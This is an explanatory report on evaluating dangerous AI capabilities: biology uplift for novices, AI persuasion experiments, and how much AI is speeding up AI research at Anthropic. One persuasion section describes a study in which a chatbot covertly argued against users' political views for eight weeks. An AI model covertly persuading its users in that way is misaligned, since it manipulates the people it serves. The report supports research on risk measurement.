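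The result for o3 doesn't establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. AI may have been more capable than the experts had thought, which would be a reason to worry more, or the exam may have been a weaker sign of danger than they had thought, which would be a reason to put less weight on their 1.5% estimate. Events won't soon show which estimate is right, because a year without such an epidemic is about equally likely under both. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without one before the evidence would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

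The same experts thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI had that effect but companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### A trial with 153 novices

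The second measure comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. After everyone had four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off.

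The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. For each task they received a goal but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

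| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet-only group and four in the AI group completed the whole sequence (last row), so the trial provided no evidence that AI helped novices do so.

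The secondary results are more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for growing cells just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a difference that did meet the standard. However, the researchers made several such comparisons, so one significant result is weak evidence.

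Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence. If more people in one group start a task, that group is likely to be ahead at most of the later steps too.

AI seems to have helped novices most with the tasks they were best able to do without it. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, but fewer than one in five assembled the DNA, and AI did not improve that rate. Even if every participant with AI had grown cells and produced the virus, at most 16% could have completed all three core tasks.

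### What the trial could have missed

The trial had too few successes to measure a small effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded. At that rate, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

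To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered outcome because they added it after the fact and it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. Both analyses are consistent with a modest benefit but make a fivefold one unlikely, at least for people like these using mid-2025 models.

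The trial also left out parts of the real problem, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas a determined attacker could take much longer.

### Forecasting the trial

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks:

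| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly expected too much from AI, and the small size of the trial does not explain their error. If each participant in the AI group had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer of the 77 would succeed in only about one in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen in about 0.4% of trials. The 12% forecast for the internet-only group is much easier to defend, because five or fewer of the 76 participants would then succeed in about 9% of trials.

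Superforecasters came closest for both groups, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. With so few people in each category, none of the differences was statistically significant, though the order stayed the same in more than three quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamplings. Virologists did better at predicting the relative effect of AI, with medians implying that it would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists' main error was to overestimate novices in general.

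These forecasters may have overestimated AI partly because of the exam. The institute heard about the trial in August 2025, four months after SecureBio published its scores, so respondents could have known that models had outscored virologists on the exam. Parry and colleagues do not report whether the scores influenced their forecasts.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents saw the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine people raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 made no change. They had expected the opposite result to change their views much more than this one did. The median respondent would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and only 5% without, and at 1.3% if half succeeded.

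That last figure is slightly lower than the 1.5% in the earlier study. So the earlier experts' estimate of the risk if a model matches a top team on an exam was about the same as the later respondents' estimate of the risk if half of all novices complete the core tasks. The two studies had different participants and defined the outbreak slightly differently. But after the trial, it is hard to believe that the two events are equally alarming, because the first has already happened and the second is far from happening.

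The respondents also predicted what repeats of the trial would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a gap about as large as the effect of one participant's outcome on the success rate. Forecasters seem to have moved very close to a single noisy result. If models have improved at laboratory advice as fast as at most other things, these forecasts could prove too low, as the earlier exam forecasts did.

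### Why the exam and the trial disagree

The exam and the trial covered different material. SecureBio's exam left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use. A model can therefore beat virologists on their specialities and still make mistakes that stop a novice's project.

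The more common explanation is a lack of hands-on skill, but this can't explain the whole gap. Written answers can't give someone dexterity, and novices may learn to handle samples or judge the health of cells more easily by watching someone else do it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. However, the researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill, and it turned out to be much easier than that. It was also the core task on which AI's benefit was clearest.

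Novices also have trouble getting the best out of a model. The exam gives a model a well-described problem in technical language, whereas a novice first has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and then judge whether the answer makes sense. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although most of the exam's questions include one. This is also an elicitation gap, but it comes from the user. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to rate the models as less helpful, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

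A trial also takes so long that the models it tests are old by the time the results appear. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the newest models were six months old. An evaluator can give a new model an exam on the day the model is finished, but a trial of this kind needs a laboratory, 150 people and two months of work before analysis can begin.

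### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to combine the speed of exams with the realism of trials. They define uplift U as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Researchers would collect trials of older models and fit a regression that relates uplift to the same models' benchmark scores:

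U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a score on one benchmark, and each β is a fitted weight. A developer would put a new model's scores into the formula and get a predicted uplift within hours. Developers would run human trials as spot checks, and as follow-ups when the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

The main obstacle is a shortage of trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list the public trials, few of which share a task. On one virology task, Anthropic has reported uplift of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. A regression on three benchmarks can usually fit three trials perfectly, even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift. Scores on most benchmarks also rise together as models improve, so even with more trials it would be hard to tell which benchmark matters.

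The trials are also noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, but the company's next report gave 1.5 for the same model on that kind of task. That difference of 0.6 is more than half the difference of 1.0 between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, which had an uplift of 2.5 in the later report.

Ratios are especially unstable when few people succeed. The laboratory trial's main result corresponds to an uplift of 0.79, but the figure would have been 1.23 if one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that AI had given people a new ability. But even if 6.6% of people can do a task unaided, a comparison group of ten will contain no successes about half the time.

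A regression would also have to be fitted to the right kind of task. Opus 4 more than doubled people's scores at drafting plans, but it was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, where AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The trial's interval is wide enough to include an uplift of 2.5, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, a developer that had fitted the regression to written plans could easily have overestimated how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

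The proposal could still be useful for small updates to a model that researchers have already tested in a trial with people. It is least reliable for a model that scores far above any model in the earlier trials, because the formula then has to extrapolate. If its prediction is too low, researchers won't run the trial that would have revealed the error.

### How developers decided

In May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. Its rules required stricter precautions, known as ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 provided this much help, so it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards.

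Under this reasoning, Anthropic needed to show only that its evidence of safety was too weak, not that the model was dangerous. This rule suits tests that can establish a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. It also makes false alarms more likely, because a developer with poor tests cannot rule much out.

The numerical threshold seems to have mattered less than the overall judgment. *AI and biological risk* reports that Anthropic had set a fivefold uplift in its planning trial as the level of significant risk, and Opus 4 reached only half of that. It also relays Epoch AI's criticism that the comparison group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. No model could have reached that unless the scale went above 100%.

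The later laboratory trial suggests that Opus 4 did not give novices a large advantage in practical work. This does not show that the safeguards were a mistake, since Anthropic had said only that it was uncertain, and the trial did not include more skilled people. But precautions can also hinder legitimate researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also be used to cause harm.

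By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. It thought the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, though it was uncertain.

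In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A trial with novices provides little evidence about skilled users like these, who can already do the laboratory work and are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

The decision about CB-2 relies heavily on human judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case for placing the model below CB-2 depended on its failures in exercises with experts and non-experts. The model did not provide good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1's release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed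 the new model below CB-2 too. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the same weaknesses.

In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's exercise with teams of participants. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

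Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden change. The models' strengths are growing steadily, and a few persistent weaknesses keep the models below the threshold. If someone finds a way around those weaknesses, the models' existing strengths could suddenly become dangerous. This might not require a new model, because the teams also had serious problems with the software around Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic or a user could improve that software separately.

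Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold. Unless that is known, nobody can use the rise from 8.4 to 15 days to estimate when a model will cross it.

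## Persuasion: a size trend and the experiments that followed

Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is only by testing people, as with measuring how much it helps with biology. They randomly assign some participants to receive an argument, then compare their opinions with those of participants who did not. In 2024, an experiment of this kind suggested that larger language models would soon stop being much more persuasive than smaller ones. Two years later, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

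### Single messages from 24 models

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write short arguments on ten US political issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. Twenty-two were openly available models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave these models the same brief training in following instructions. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models whose sizes the researchers had to guess.

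Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each issue, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read one of these messages, a message written by a person, or nothing, and then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100.

Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The fitted trend was

effect = a + 1.26 · ln(parameters)

where a is a constant. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds 1.26 × ln 10, or about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters. This is what the researchers meant by sharply diminishing returns. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the human writers.

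A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, however, since it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in model size. The researchers also tried curves that could bend away from that trend, and these did not fit significantly better. Their claim of an "imminent ceiling" came from a separate analysis of why larger models did better. They gave each message one mark for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the right side. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had full marks, so greater size could not raise their score.

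This is weaker evidence than the fitted trend. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and a three-mark score can't distinguish a competent argument from a brilliant one. They advised readers to treat the explanation as tentative.

They also limited their claim of a ceiling to single messages from models not trained to persuade, and listed conversation, specialised training and better prompts as questions for later work. The journal version included the single-message limit in its title, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025).

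### What conversation, training and prompts added

Many of the same researchers then tested these other factors. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. The experiments gave a separate estimate for each change:

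| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
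| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |

Post-training is the training a developer gives a model after its main training on text. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the 3.5 points came from whatever OpenAI changed in post-training between August 2024 and March 2025. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, gaining as much from size would take about 160 times the compute. If compute increases fourfold each year, that is more than three and a half years of growth, whereas OpenAI made the gain in under eight months.

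The effect of size was close to the earlier estimate. The 2024 trend measured size in parameters and the new one used compute, so the old slope has to be converted before the two can be compared. Ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute if the amount of training data stays the same, and about 100 times if the data grow in proportion. The old slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters therefore equals 1.5 to 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the new estimate is within that range.

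The available data also support the ceiling for single messages. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, which implies that their single messages moved opinion by about 7.2 and 6.9 points. GPT-4.5's messages did no better even though it probably had more than five times the training compute. The two figures come from different experiments, so this is only a rough check.

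Among commercial models, compute did not reliably predict persuasiveness even in conversation. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which Hackenburg and colleagues believed to be much larger. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models and found clear differences between companies. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, though the models as a group beat standard campaign advertisements.

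A small model can also become a strong persuader. For the third and fourth rows of the table, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The first model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second chose one. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A rule that applied only to models above a certain size would not have covered this model.

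The changes that increased persuasion most also led models to make more factual claims. Each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the claims were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people.

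### Debaters and canvassers

This finding led Hackenburg and colleagues to suggest in 2025 that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the two directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). People discussed a British policy issue by text with either a competitive debater or one of several leading models, without knowing which. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

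| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

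The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because speed, length and claims all changed together, this result alone can't prove that the claims made the difference. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average persuasive effect very well (R² = 0.89).

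If volume is the AI's main advantage, the experiment's design may have exaggerated its lead. To stop people from using AI, the chat software did not let them paste in text. They also could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster than these participants.

The AI was also better at raising money. People talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

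### Choosing what to extrapolate

Later data are consistent with the 2024 trend for what it measured, but anyone who took it as a limit on AI persuasion in general would have been wrong within about a year. The researchers had warned against part of this inference, although they also presented the work as evidence about the likely influence of "near-future" models.

The trend could not have predicted the later results because the experiment, to isolate the effect of size, kept the format, the prompts and the open models' instruction training nearly constant. The data therefore contained almost no information about the effect of changing them. AISI's hacking trend had a similar problem, because every model on it had the same token limit. Holding other factors constant is the right way to measure the effect of size, but a forecast of persuasion also has to allow for those factors to change.

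A forecaster could instead put release date on the horizontal axis. Newer models tend to be larger and to have better post-training, so a trend over time would include both. It would still miss the effect of conversation if every test used single messages. It also would not show what caused the improvement, which a forecaster needs to know to judge whether the improvement will continue.

Post-training is hard to extrapolate because it isn't a quantity. Researchers can measure the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o, but they can't meaningfully calculate what ten times as much of the same change would do. At best, a forecaster can collect many such gains and assume that future ones will be similar in size.

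Persuasion could be plotted against the length of the exchange, but the experiments give little basis for a trend line. One message and a nine-minute conversation are only two points, and people could leave the conversations when they wanted, so those who talked longer may have differed from the rest.

The number of factual claims looks more promising, since it helps explain the effects of prompts, post-training and the AI's speed. But this relation also flattens. At 0.3 points per claim, the 25 extra claims the AI made without limits should have added 7.5 points, but the actual difference was 4.2. There must also be some limit to how many claims a person can take in during a short conversation.

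The choice of outcome also matters, because a trend in opinion change is a poor guide to how many people AI could get to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and behaviour, such as signing petitions. They found that effects on the two can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

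### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these conversation experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

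Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 points are a change in the share of people who choose an answer, so they aren't comparable with the debaters' 8 or the AI's 13, which are average movements on a scale from 0 to 100.)

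Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a fair conclusion about an assistant that waits for politics to come up. But the effect may have been small because the topic rarely came up, because covert arguments are weak, or because early effects had faded by the end. If the first reason was the main one, a chatbot that raised the topic more often might have a larger effect, though users might also notice.

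### Reach and lasting effects

An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the researchers included the cost of reaching people and estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest.

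Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that experimental results have not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion. But modest effects would be hard to detect there. If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 13 points, the average shift across all voters would be less than one point, even before the effect began to fade.

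Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The loss seems to slow down over time. If the effect kept falling to 40% of its size each month, as a forecaster might extrapolate from the first month, only 1% would remain after five months. Roughly 15% remained in the comparison with human experts.

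Nobody has shown what happens when people have many openly persuasive conversations over months. Each conversation might restore the lost effect or add to it, or people might stop listening. The covert experiment does not answer this because it repeated the contact but hid the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open how well AI would do in speech, against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, or when the decision is a vote rather than a £1 donation.

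## AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers can measure how persuasive AI is by randomly assigning people to hear its arguments, but they can't run a similar experiment on how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory's research, because nobody can run the same laboratory for the same year with and without AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If that happened, other dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would arrive sooner.

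Evaluators can test parts of AI research. Anthropic has each new model try to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But speeding up code is only a small part of research, so these results don't show how much faster Anthropic was producing better models. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

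Harder research tasks take longer to judge, since finding out whether a new training method works well may take months of experiments. The most relevant evidence is also secret, because a developer's competitors would like to know about its unreleased models, its experiments and its use of computing power.

For most of 2026, the public evidence was therefore what developers disclosed about their own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code as a few years earlier, but says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding agents must still have more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Staff surveys are also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample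 size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Even a real gain in productivity can have a small effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is just one part of research labour, and progress also depends on computing power and data.

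### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, surveys, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

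METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
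| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

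A one-time jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress can look the same for a while but lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year, and then one unusually large model adds another 12 points at once. The index rises by 24 points that year but by only 12 the next. If the rate had doubled instead, the index would rise by 24 points in both years.

Readers can check only part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

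The difference between public and private information had already mattered in August. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's risk report described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double, while the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

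The acceleration had begun about a year before the assessment, so the assessment gave no advance warning of it. Forecasters had not given much warning either. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### From a faster trend to its cause

METR's estimate of the pace is much better supported than its estimate of the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

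The cause of an acceleration can't be determined from the change in slope alone. Epoch AI links the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, not to automated research. It also notes that several things changed within the same few months, including how much computing power models used to answer questions. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of that faster period. The arrival of reasoning models therefore can't by itself explain why Anthropic's progress sped up again.

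Continued growth in reinforcement learning might explain some of the recent progress in AI abilities. Developers can quickly increase the share of their computing power that goes to it while that share is small, but not indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons* predicted on this basis that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic may also have trained its models harder on the kinds of task in its index, which would make their scores rise faster than their general ability. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Its lower figure of 1.4 for all developers could fit this explanation, but METR offers two others for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case Anthropic's own trend could be the better guide.

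Computing power is the most developed rival explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But Denain and Wu explain that the final training run is only the last step in a long process. Companies also use computing power to test ideas at various scales, generate training data and train models they never release.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this experimental computing power deserves much of the credit. The argument uses a model of Greenblatt's:

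software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to expand experiment compute by the same factor. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with labour contributing 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute.

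The weakest assumption is that extra computing power always costs the same. Anthropic would have to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers, and the cost could rise steeply. But Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of each additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The interviews also fit the compute explanation. One researcher told METR that the only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, not code.

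Developers also had more money to spend on computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026.

METR and Tadepalli may disagree partly about how much of the speedup to credit to AI. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI could write the code for them, METR could reasonably credit the whole speedup to AI. That is the right approach for finding out whether the speedup would have happened without AI, but Tadepalli's is better for predicting whether limiting experiment compute would slow research down.

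The choice makes a large difference to the result. If the causes of the acceleration simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to:

| Measured pace | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The lowest figure is about what *My picture of the present in AI* estimated, and the highest would mean a major change in how AI develops.

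### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra also used the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Progress comes from training compute and better software. Suppose software used to contribute 60% of it. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve about 2.7 times as fast for total progress to double (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2).

Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute has not grown faster than before, labour must be about 7 times as productive (2.7²). Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, rising to about 10 after several months of faster progress because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain.

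A tenfold gain means that AI is as useful as making every researcher think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast, which is much more than writing ten times as much code. When Anthropic suggested a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a fourfold speed-up in this sense very unlikely.

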